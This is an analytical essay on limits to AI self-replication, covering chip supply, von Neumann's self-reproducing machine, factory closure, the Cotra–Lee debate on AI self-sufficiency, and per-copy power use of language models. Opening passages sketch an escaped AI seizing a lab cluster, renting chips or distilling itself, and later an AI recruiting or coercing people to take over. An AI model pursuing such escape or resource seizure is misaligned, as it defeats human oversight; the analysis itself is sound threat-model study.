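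The joke is a fair criticism of stories in which an AI escapes and then has all the hardware it wants. But buying from Nvidia is only one way to get chips. The baby AGI must already be running on some, and if it is in the laboratory that trained it, a nearby cluster could run hundreds of thousands of copies. The AGI would first have to get control of that cluster, which is a security problem and has little to do with chip supply.

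An AI could also buy chips from another seller. Later in the same interview, Andreessen discussed American attempts to keep advanced chips from China, and a reported billion-dollar order from the Chinese company ByteDance. If ByteDance couldn't buy from Nvidia, he said, "somebody else is going to be willing to sell", just as Russia kept selling oil to countries that ignored the embargo. An AI with money could presumably find the same sellers, or rent chips by the hour. Three dozen chips, about enough for one loaded model, would cost roughly $630,000 a year at $2 an hour each. A program with no income would find that expensive, but it is a small sum for one that can do several hundred people's jobs.

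If the AI couldn't get more chips, it could try to fit more copies on the ones it had by running each copy slowly or distilling itself into a smaller model. Slow copies would be at a disadvantage in any contest with people, and a smaller model might no longer be clever enough to win one.

Chip scarcity is therefore a weak obstacle for one AI that wants a small share of the world's hardware. It is a much stronger limit on the total number of copies, because buying or stealing chips takes them from other users without adding to the world's stock. Once AI had taken over all the chips it could use and run out of ways to use them better, it could grow further only by building, or paying people to build, the chip plants and generators that Andreessen said would alarm him.

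## The view that lasting replication requires machines that build machines

An AI that had taken over every useful chip in the world would still depend on the people who make chips, because chips wear out. If an AI ran on a million chips that lasted five years on average, it would need 200,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. People who take this third view therefore say that an AI can fully replicate only if it can reproduce everything it depends on, including the mines and factories.

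Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky adapted, turned this idea into something people can forecast. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and supporting industry, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain and eventually replace its own infrastructure to avoid shutting down. To keep growing once it had run out of software improvements, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and construct new buildings and power plants.

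One objection is that everything that reproduces depends on something else. The mathematician John Kemeny, quoted in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), pointed out that neither a machine nor a human being can make a copy of itself out of nothing. A virus relies on the machinery of the cell it infects to build its copies, and an AI that copies its weights onto other people's computers is in much the same position. Viruses are extremely numerous, so dependence doesn't have to keep a population small. Unlike cells, however, computers don't make more of themselves. The third view is therefore more convincing about how long replication can last than about the next few years, when people will presumably keep making and selling chips.

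### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann showed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that a machine can build another machine at least as complicated as itself. A machine might seem able to make only simpler things, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it as well as rules for building it. The book was published after his death and includes lectures he gave in 1949.

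He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds, including girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that join or cut, and simple logic switches. The self-reproducing system has four components:

- The constructor, *A*, reads a description of any machine *X* and builds *X* from the loose parts, using up the description as it works.
- The copier, *B*, takes a description and makes two copies of it, without acting on what it contains.
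- The controller, *C*, switches the other two on and off in the right order.
- The description, written φ(*X*), is a chain of girders in which a side piece stands for a one and a gap for a zero.

To reproduce, the machine needs a description of itself, φ(*A* + *B* + *C*). The controller starts the copier, which makes two copies of the description. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new *A* + *B* + *C*, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The offspring has everything its parent started with. The parent no longer has a description and can't reproduce again, but Arthur Burks, who edited the book, noted that this is easy to fix by having the copier make three copies.

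The machine must follow the description to build its offspring, and must also copy the description so that the offspring has its own. Without that copy, the offspring could not build another machine and the line would end there.

Von Neumann's description needs to cover only *A*, *B* and *C*, because the copier duplicates the description mechanically. This avoids an endless series of descriptions, each describing the one before. He also avoided circularity by defining all three units to work for any *X* before choosing *X* to be the machine itself.

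*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that biologists later found a similar arrangement in living cells. Ribosomes build proteins by following genetic instructions, while enzymes called DNA polymerases copy the DNA without interpreting it.

Copying a model's weights resembles only the copier's job in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. The weights are not plans for building the computer that runs them. To reproduce in von Neumann's sense, an AI would need those plans and a constructor that could carry them out. At present, building such a computer takes a large part of the world's industry and the people who run it.

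His machine can also make other things. If the description includes an extra device, the offspring will have it too, so the machines can produce useful goods while they multiply. He thought this kind of reproduction needed a minimum level of complexity, perhaps millions of parts, below which machines could make only simpler machines.

Von Neumann's proof assumes that the parts already exist. He said that by not asking how they are made, he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also put off the question of energy. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, adds that his design has no way to maintain itself, so outside damage could easily stop it.

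### Closure

Engineers use the term closure for how much of this a system can do for itself. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the NASA report, distinguishes several kinds. A factory has parts closure if it can make every part of every machine in it. Matter closure also requires it to obtain and process all the materials. Energy closure requires it to generate enough power in the right form, and information closure requires it to control the whole process without outside direction. The factory must also make enough of each part quickly enough.

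Parts closure is hard because each new machine that fills a gap has parts of its own. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines needed to make each kind add an average of 0.5 new kinds to the list of parts required. The first 1,000 add 500, those add 250, and the list ends at 2,000. If each kind adds 0.9, the list ends at 10,000, and if each adds one or more, it never ends. The world economy shows that a finite list is possible, since its factories were all made with the products of other factories. *Feasibility* leaves open how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

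People often measure closure by mass, which can make a system look more independent than it is. For example, a 100-ton factory might make 95 tons of each new factory itself and import 5 tons of chips and other electronics. If the number of factories doubles every year, one factory becomes 1,024 after ten years, and the 1,023 new ones require 5,115 tons of imports. If the supplier can ship only 50 tons a year, the factories can add at most ten new ones a year, however many already exist, so growth is no longer exponential.

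Wear makes this worse. If each factory uses half a ton of imported replacements a year, 100 factories will use the whole 50 tons and growth will stop. Raising closure to 99%, and cutting the replacements in proportion, would only raise the limit to 500 factories. If the shipments stopped, all 500 would eventually fail because they couldn't make the remaining 1%.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlement, makes the same point about a factory that is 99% local by mass but depends completely on imported electronics, seals and catalysts. A stockpile can delay the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a 200-ton reserve with no resupply lasts 6.85 years if the settlement recovers 98% of what it uses and 137 years if it recovers 99.9%.

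Freitas and Merkle cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, as a real example of nearly complete parts closure. Ford brought in ore, coal and rubber from its own mines and plantations and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. But that closure applied to cars, and a plant that can make every part of a car may still be unable to build its own steelworks.

Freitas and Merkle also cite the engineer George Friedman, who argued that US factories prove full closure is possible, because together they can make more factories. Critics replied that these factories depend on people, who also have to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle answer that an economy that makes all of its own structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it. That definition is reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't help with Cotra's test, which assumes that everyone is dead.

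### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed early attempt to design a self-replicating factory came from a NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara in 1980. The year before, a NASA working group had considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from a 100-ton starting payload. It estimated that ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years and self-replicating machinery less than 20. According to Freitas and Merkle, the leaders of the summer study still planned to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication until NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted on it in the third week. Four participants, including Freitas, then formed their own team.

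The proposed 100-ton "seed" would unfold on the Moon into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would pave the ground with melted lunar soil and dig up more soil for a chemical plant to separate into useful materials. Other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed would use about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough for one copy.

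The team chose the mass and the replication time partly as convenient trial values. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly 100 tons, the mass of the seed. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described the design as a proof of principle with "only crude estimates" for its numbers.

If each factory works alone to build a copy of itself, the number doubles every working year after a first year of setting up, which gives 512 factories after ten working years. If all the factories work together on each new one, it is finished sooner and can help build the next. Reaching *N* factories then takes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N* working years, so the number grows about 2.7-fold a year and reaches 12,367 after ten. In the growth table in *Feasibility*, each working year takes two calendar years, so either result would take 20 calendar years.

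To estimate closure, the team compared the elements a factory needs with those in lunar soil. By their figures, the soil is 13.2% iron but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the plant recovers 93% of each. For each kilogram of machinery, a hypothetical factory that was half iron and 1% copper would have to process about 4 kilograms of soil to get the iron and about 750 kilograms to get the copper.

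The team's design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to reach full closure. With the 84 elements that American industry used, the figure was 2,984 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less was enough for more than 90% closure. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to accept 90–95% closure and import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts". These would probably be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

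This calculation shows that the Moon has the right elements, but it is little evidence that a factory could turn them into parts. Silicon makes up a fifth of lunar soil, and a factory could extract tons of it without being able to make a single chip. The design did include chip-making, but the team had a much weaker basis for its chip plant than for its bulldozers. The mass table lists 3 tons of electronics equipment in brackets, and its lowest total for the seed, 63.1 tons, excludes that equipment.

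*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* proposed approaching full replication in stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made subassemblies, and the copy would have to do the same. In the next stage, the robot would also build other useful objects. Later systems would start from metal bars and sheets, and eventually from raw minerals. The first stage is close to von Neumann's machine, which was also supplied with parts, and only the last stage is full replication. NASA never funded the programme.

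Later designs have also depended on electronics made elsewhere. Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, observed that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, which puts chips at the top of the list of "vitamin parts", the components a self-replicating machine must get from outside. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), a spacecraft makes many of its own components but brings its circuitry from Earth. The first version of RepRap, a 3D printer meant to print copies of itself, could make half of its plastic parts and none of its metal parts or electronics, according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016).

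*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) suggests starting with simple machines that can't copy themselves, rather than a complete self-replicating system, and having each generation build a more advanced one. But a fast-growing space industry would soon need huge amounts of electronics from Earth unless it could make its own. Leaving out chip production would be even harder for an AI, because chips are the main thing it needs more of.

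### How soon AI could do without people

People who forecast AI now disagree about the same problem of the last few per cent, except that the missing input is human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January post she said it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

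Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, so better AI might have many bodies to control as soon as it arrived. She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots were clearly doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, ten years of doubling would produce about 10 million robots in total, enough for the millions of bodies Cotra has in mind for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion, and 14 years of doubling would produce about 160 million.

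Lee accepts that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has started, but he doesn't think current robots are good enough to start it. Their hands are far less sensitive and precise than human hands. He also worries about energy use, reliability and repairs. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor failed after a week of use would have to go back to the factory every time. A hundred million such robots would need more than 5 billion repairs a year, mostly done by other robots that were also breaking down.

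Lee's main example was Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunches at four miles an hour. It worked well when he saw it about six years before the debate, and he expected such robots to be everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. This is good evidence that a working prototype can take a long time to spread. It is weaker evidence about chip plants because, as Lee himself said, lunch delivery has thin profit margins.

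They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants with only the machines and textbooks left behind. He said thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of this work, since automating it is profitable. She also expects future AI to be better at learning unfamiliar tasks by reading, experimenting and correcting its mistakes.

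Her second reply is the stronger one. AIs that lost their human workers could learn what they didn't already know, as long as they did so before their working chips and spare parts ran out. A large stockpile would give them more time. But if restarting the plants took decades, as in Lee's example, few of the original chips would probably still work.

The profit argument depends on what limits chip production. Lee doubted that replacing the staff of a chip plant would make it run much faster, and thought most of the routine work was probably automated already. The moderator, Clara Collier, said Americans always bring up a shortage of trained workers when they discuss building more chip plants at home. Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Lee agreed more plants would be profitable, but suspected the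 hard part was passing on the Taiwanese experts' knowledge.

Even a strong profit motive might not eliminate the last human jobs. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it. These workers would be scattered around the world, some at particular mines in Chile. The companies would already have made nearly all the available savings and would have little reason to automate the remaining work, so the AI would still fail Cotra's test. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would take over many of these leftover tasks at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. If she is right, companies would not need a separate business case for automating each task.

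Cotra also thinks AI might get around the robot problem by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle calculate from the design of a proposed molecular arm that it could assemble its own mass in about 4 seconds, compared with 24 days for a machine that makes microchips. Lee thinks a sufficiently clever AI would probably find some solution of this kind, but that it could take decades.

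Lee and Cotra largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Both would look at how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable those robots are. Lee would focus particularly on cost and ease of repair. He would conclude he was wrong if the number of robots rose rapidly, even if their hands were still poor. Cotra would look for steady improvement in robotic hands and in AI that can control a robot through varied tasks. If that AI stopped improving, she would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer.

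If specialised machines took over more and more of chip-making and power generation while humanoid robots remained rare, Cotra would see this as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would see it as a sign that people were still essential.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people the AI population needs to keep going. She guesses that it now needs tens of millions. Lee thinks that AI directing people through cameras and earpieces could run a society a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he doubts that a few thousand people would be enough. Cotra warns that if the number did fall that low, an AI trying to take over might be able to recruit or coerce all the people it needed.

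## How much hardware and electricity one running copy uses

All three views depend on an estimate of how much hardware and electricity one running copy uses. A copy of Kimi K2.6 running on its own server draws about 14 kilowatts, so a million such copies would draw about 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of fourteen large nuclear reactors. If the copies shared chips as efficiently as Epoch AI calculates is possible, a million would draw about 12 megawatts. Most of this difference comes from how many copies use one loaded set of weights at the same time. How much text each copy has to keep track of and how fast it writes also matter.

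### Reading and writing

A model first processes all of a request's input at once, a stage called prefill. For each token, it calculates numbers called keys and values and stores them for later use in the KV cache, which is held in the chips' fast memory. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation before writing each new token.

Then the model writes its answer, a step called decoding. It produces one token, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and uses the longer cache to produce the next. Because each token depends on the tokens before it, the tokens of a single answer can't be produced in parallel.

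The arithmetic for each token has two parts. The first is two FLOP for each parameter the model uses, as in Davidson's formula. Kimi K2.6 is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many parts, so it uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. That comes to 64 billion FLOP. The model also compares each token with everything before it, a step called attention. Epoch AI counts this as

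attention FLOP per token = 2 × (*d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ) × context length × heads × layers

Here *d*ₖ and *d*ᵥ are the number of values in one key and one value, heads are comparisons the model makes side by side, and layers are successive rounds of processing. The attention computation per token rises with the length of the context, so the total for reading a whole document rises with the square of its length.

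The 72-chip GB200 rack needs about 1 millisecond of computation for an input of 8,000 tokens, with about 0.7 milliseconds spent on the arithmetic on the weights and the rest on attention. The resulting cache takes up 280 megabytes.

### Why a batch is cheap

Each time the rack writes a token for every copy in a batch, it has to do the arithmetic for all of them and also move data from memory to the processors. Epoch AI assumes that the rack can do both at once, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two:

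time per step = the larger of (*B* × *F* ÷ *C*) and ((*W* + *B* × *K*) ÷ *M*)

*B* is the number of copies in the batch, *F* the FLOP per token and *C* the rack's speed in FLOP/s. *W* is the size of the weights, *K* the size of one copy's cache and *M* the memory bandwidth. The weights appear only once in the formula, however many copies there are. For Kimi K2.6, that is 500 GB per step, whether the rack is writing for 200 copies or 800. (A very small batch needs less, because it doesn't call on every expert. A lone copy uses about 16 GB of weights per token.)

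Writing mostly keeps the memory busy and reading mostly keeps the processors busy. Operators therefore mix the two, reading new requests while the rack writes answers to earlier ones. With inputs of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's formula for completing a whole batch becomes

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5*B* and (869 + 0.5*B*)

By this formula, the rack would take 0.87 seconds to handle one request and 1.3 seconds to handle 869, so it can do 869 times as much work in about 50% more time.

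In a batch of 869, each copy writes about 770 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can read. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users find acceptable. An ideal rack could serve about 19,000 copies at that speed, far more than the batch of 870 mentioned earlier.

Real racks produce less than Epoch AI's original formula predicts. Epoch adjusted the formula to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, and concluded that chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. Each step also loses 5 milliseconds to delays such as communication between chips. The adjusted estimate includes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This can triple the writing speed for a given batch when memory is the bottleneck. The adjustment reduces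 the rack's estimated output from just over 600,000 tokens per second to about 400,000, enough for 11,400 copies at 35 tokens per second.

Sharing doesn't help with the cache, because every copy has its own. At 128,000 tokens, one copy of Kimi K2.6 has a cache of about 4.5 GB. With 110 such copies in a batch, the rack reads as much cache as weights at every step, and adding more copies saves little.

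### From a rack to watts

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives the power draw as 1.87 kilowatts per chip, including the ordinary processors, the network and a share of the cooling, or about 135 kilowatts for the rack. Supermicro, which sells the rack, lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kilowatts. Divided among 11,400 copies, or about 160 per chip, 135 kilowatts is about 12 watts per copy.

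The power a copy uses rises quickly with longer inputs. Epoch AI gives combined output figures for about 48,000 racks, including some of the newer GB300 racks. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that a GB300 rack draws about 153 kilowatts. Epoch AI's figures imply that an average rack generates about 125,000 tokens per second when each request has 25,000 tokens of input, but only about 10,000 when each has 128,000. A copy generating 35 tokens per second therefore draws about 40 watts in the first case and 480 watts in the second. Increasing the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplies the computation that uses the model's weights to read it by 16, and the attention computation by 256.

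The 480-watt figure applies if the rack reads all 128,000 tokens afresh for each 1,000-token answer. AI agents rarely work this way, because each request mostly repeats the earlier conversation, which the rack can keep in its cache. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites a study of GitHub Copilot's coding agent in which the median request had 68,000 tokens of context and 247 tokens of output. About 93% of the context was already cached, leaving about 5,000 tokens to read. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request.

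Cached text still takes up memory, and the chips have to read it for each new token. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that cached context made up 94.8% of the tokens coding agents processed, and that the context grew 5.3-fold over a session. An agent that works for hours on one conversation therefore needs more memory and energy as the conversation grows, unless it replaces earlier text with a summary.

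These figures are for a model smaller than the best closed ones. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as Kimi's developer charges for Kimi K2.6. It guesses that OpenAI's prices are about twice its costs, while Kimi's developer roughly breaks even. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6, and a short-context copy of GPT-5.5 might draw 45 watts.

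### The first copy and the thousandth

A copy running alone needs enough chips to hold all the model's weights. According to Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell*, the trillion-parameter Kimi model in four-bit form fits comfortably on eight B200 chips. Performance figures from SemiAnalysis imply that eight such chips, with their share of the supporting equipment, draw about 14 kilowatts. That would supply about fourteen American homes, by the conversion used earlier for a one-gigawatt data centre.

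Running additional copies on the same server takes hardly any more power. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Where Does the Energy Go?* with a two-chip server running Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. When the server worked on one maths problem at a time, it wrote about 48 tokens per second and used 29.8 joules per token, or about 1,430 watts. When it answered up to about 20 chat requests at a time, it wrote 1,494 tokens per second and drew 1,375 watts, so about 20 copies used slightly less power than one.

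In the chat tests, raising the load from one new request per second to 16 increased output by 1,093 tokens per second and power draw by 190 watts. If each copy generates 35 tokens per second, that is about 6 watts per additional copy.

This continues until the hardware is full. A second rack of the kind Epoch AI modelled would draw up to another 135 kilowatts, and if only one copy used it, that copy would be as inefficient as the first. For a company that already has thousands of racks, one more is a small increase, so the average power per copy is a good guide to how much power additional copies will need.

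For anyone with a single server, including an escaped AI running on rented hardware, the first copy accounts for nearly the whole cost. An AI that can afford one eight-chip server for itself can run perhaps 50 copies there at 64 tokens per second for about the same price, judging by SemiAnalysis's measurements of the same chips.

Copies can share in this way only if they run the same weights. Ten different models of this size, each with one user, would take up ten servers, even though a thousand users of one model might fit on a fraction of a rack. If many AIs each learned different things and stored them by changing their weights, they would therefore cost much more to run than the same number of identical copies.

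### Measurements on shared chips

The best evidence from a working service comes from figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025 and Atlas Cloud reproduced. Over 24 hours, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 eight-chip servers to generate 168 billion tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. That is about 93,000 copies running at once, or roughly 400 per server. DeepSeek gave no power figure, but the numbers in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* imply that servers with the similar H200 chip draw 11 kilowatts each. If DeepSeek's servers drew the same, each copy used about 27 watts.

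The most useful test for agents is described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The test replays recorded sessions in which agents fix problems in real software, and adds agents until the system can no longer maintain a set speed. The average input is about 27,000 tokens, and the system may reuse cached text. According to NVIDIA, GB300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, supported 61,400 agents per megawatt, while H200 chips supported 2,600. These figures include only the power of the chips and their memory, which is 16 watts per agent on the GB300. Including the rest of the rack and the cooling raises the total to 37 watts per agent.

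Tuning may explain part of the 24-fold gap between the two chips, since NVIDIA supplied the settings for its new rack, while Artificial Analysis worked out its own for the older chip. Memory probably matters too. At four bits per parameter, the model's weights would take up 800 GB. An eight-chip H200 server has roughly 1,130 GB, which would leave little room for the agents' caches, while a GB300 rack has about 20,000 GB.

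The "agents" in this test also don't write continuously. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* explains that each one pauses after using a tool, for a median of about a second, and the chips can serve other agents meanwhile. The test therefore slightly understates the hardware and electricity needed for a copy that never pauses.

SemiAnalysis has measured Kimi K2.6 itself on GB200 racks, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Its throughput figures count both, so the model wrote only about a ninth of the tokens counted. The table converts these results and those above into watts per copy. Every row covers the whole server, and all but the last, Luo and colleagues' test of a single coding agent, also include a share of the cooling.

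| Measurement | Tokens per second per copy | Copies per chip | Watts per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, H800 chips | 21 | 51 | 27 |
| Coding agents, GB300 chips | 30 | 57.5 | 37 |
| Coding agents, H200 chips | 30 | 1.4 | 980 |
| Kimi K2.6, GB200 chips | 64 | 16 | 120 |
| Kimi K2.6, GB200 chips | 103 | 1.7 | 1,100 |
| Kimi K2.6, GB200 chips | 141 | 0.6 | 3,200 |
| One agent alone, 27-billion-parameter model | 24 | 0.5 | 1,400 |

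(The speed in the two coding-agent rows is NVIDIA's. Artificial Analysis lists 20 tokens per second as the slowest target.)

In the 64-token row, the rack served about 1,200 users and wrote about 77,000 tokens per second, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's 400,000. Slowing the copies to 35 tokens per second would bring each one's draw to about 60 watts, even if the rack's total output didn't rise. Epoch AI had to extrapolate to a full rack, because the largest test runs it had for the Kimi models used far fewer chips. Software also makes a large difference. For the same kind of rack, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* reports only about half as many tokens per chip as in the 64-token row, even at a lower speed of 50 tokens per second.

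The 12-watt estimate is therefore probably too low for most racks running today. Roughly 25 to 60 watts seems more realistic for a copy of a very large model that writes as fast as a person reads, running on recent chips shared efficiently among many copies. A heavily used agent with a very long context could need more.

### More copies or faster ones

In the Kimi rows, a little more than doubling the speed, from 64 to 141 tokens per second, raises the power per copy about 27-fold. A faster copy has to share the hardware with fewer others, so it accounts for more of the power used to read the weights.

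In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many copies of a model one chip could run in AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research. He imagined a specialised 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 200 times the bandwidth of an H100, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 5 terabytes. Setting some memory aside for other purposes leaves 11 terabytes for caches. Dean allowed 25 gigabytes for each copy's 20,000 tokens of context, so 440 copies fit.

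The chip has to read 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of caches to write one token for each copy. At 720 terabytes per second, it can do this 45 times a second. A thousand of these chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each.

For the fastest copies, Dean spreads each set of weights across ten chips and lets only ten copies share it. Together, the ten chips can read 7,200 terabytes per second, and they need to read only about 5.3 terabytes for each token. In this setup, the same thousand chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast as before, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls by about 93%.

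Dean expects data centres in 2027 to need 550 watts per H100-equivalent, and counts each of his chips as 100 of these. The thousand chips would then draw 55 megawatts, or 125 watts per copy at the slow setting and 55 kilowatts per copy at the fast one. A company might still choose the fast setting for research in which each experiment depends on the last, as Aschenbrenner argued, but it would use about 15 times as much electricity per token.

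Dean assumes caches about 36 times as large as Kimi K2.6's for the same length of text, so many more copies of a model with caches like Kimi's could fit into memory. But he also makes the generous assumption that chips waste no time communicating when they run fast, when current hardware loses a lot of time that way.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes TileRT, software that uses a whole eight-chip B200 server for one request at a time. Running the GLM-5 model with an 8,000-token input, the server generated 340 tokens per second, less than a quarter of the about 1,500 it could have generated if memory bandwidth were the only limit. The rest of the time is mostly lost to delays, because a GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs and has to start and finish each one. TileRT merges these programs, which avoids much of the delay but not all of it. Memory bandwidth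 has doubled or tripled with each generation of chips, but the delay in fetching data has not improved.

Tests of long coding sessions show a steep trade-off between speed and the number of copies at ordinary speeds too. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*, each chip handled 6,234 tokens per second when every user got 30 per second, and 1,247 when every user got 150. Making the copies five times as fast therefore cut each chip's total throughput by a factor of five and the number of copies served at once by a factor of 25. Under the rule from Steinhardt that Aschenbrenner used, the number of copies would fall only about elevenfold.

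New hardware may reduce the electricity a copy uses. In its own test, NVIDIA found that its Vera Rubin rack handled up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the test. The GB300 is inefficient at that speed, so the gain for slower copies could be much smaller.

### Energy for a finished piece of work

Companies and researchers more often report energy per request than power per copy. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. A copy that draws 12 to 40 watts and generates 35 tokens per second uses about 0.3 to 1.1 joules per token. An 800-token answer, which is about average for the commercial traffic Epoch AI cites, would take roughly 0.08 to 0.25 watt-hours. Google's figure is at the upper end of this range, but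 Google didn't say how long the median answer was, so this is only a rough check.

Reasoning and agent work use far more energy. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the model used 313 kilojoules (0.087 kilowatt-hours) on a problem from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, when it reasoned at length before answering, and 178 kilojoules with that reasoning turned off. The energy per token was almost identical, and the difference came from the model generating 75% more tokens when it reasoned.

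In the same study, an agent attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It used an average of 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours) per task, about as much energy as 3,500 median Gemini prompts. At the server's average draw of 1,406 watts, that is about 35 minutes of work and 51,000 tokens.

The agent used 58 joules per token, 63 times as much as the server used when busy with chat requests. The maths problems, which also ran one at a time but involved no tools, used 30 joules per token, about 32 times the chat figure. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from running one task at a time, and the remaining factor of two from pauses for tools and the growing context. While the agent ran tests or searched files, the chips' power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the rest of the server stayed busy.

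A commercial provider would avoid most of this waste by running many agents together. At the 37 watts per agent in the table, 35 minutes of work would use about 0.02 kilowatt-hours, even with a much larger model. Luo and colleagues' result is a good measure of the electricity an agent uses when it runs alone on a small server, but not when a large AI company runs it.

Researchers can also underestimate energy use by measuring only the GPUs, which accounted for 55–59% of the server's electricity in the same tests. The rest went to ordinary processors, fans, power conversion and other parts. The server's readings didn't include cooling for the building.

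Failed attempts add to the energy used for each success. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) therefore divides the energy of all attempts by the number that succeed. One model it tested, Mistral Small 24B, finished every task but got only 76% of them right, so its energy per finished task was about a quarter lower than its energy per correct one. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) reports that Panigrahy and Tyagi, using this measure, found that agents took about four times as much energy as a single call to the model on the same tasks. Planning, coordination and retries added to the total. Agents used less energy than a single call when a tool could replace a long stretch of writing by the model.

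Cheaper tokens don't necessarily reduce the total either. *Energy per Successful Goal* cites Uber, which paid half as much per token after a year, while its token use grew by 450%. Its spending would have nearly tripled.

### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A shared copy that draws 25 to 60 watts is therefore in the same range, and one with a server to itself uses as much power as 700 brains. But power shows only how fast something uses energy. To compare workers, the relevant quantity is

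energy per finished job = joules per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a copy uses 1 joule per token, writes 50,000 tokens in each attempt at a job and succeeds half the time. Each success then takes 100 kilojoules, as much as a human brain uses in about 83 minutes. If the copy needs a million tokens per attempt, each success takes as much energy as a brain uses in 28 hours, though the copy's wattage could be the same in both cases.

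The AIME allows a contestant three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, in which a brain uses 14.4 kilojoules. Luo and colleagues' server used 22 times that per problem when it worked on one problem at a time. If the model could write its 10,500 tokens as efficiently as the busy server answered chat requests, it would need 9.7 kilojoules, about a third less than the contestant's brain. The two figures for the model differ only because of how many requests share the server. In practice, long answers would use somewhat more energy per token than short chats, and neither the contestant nor the model gets every problem right.

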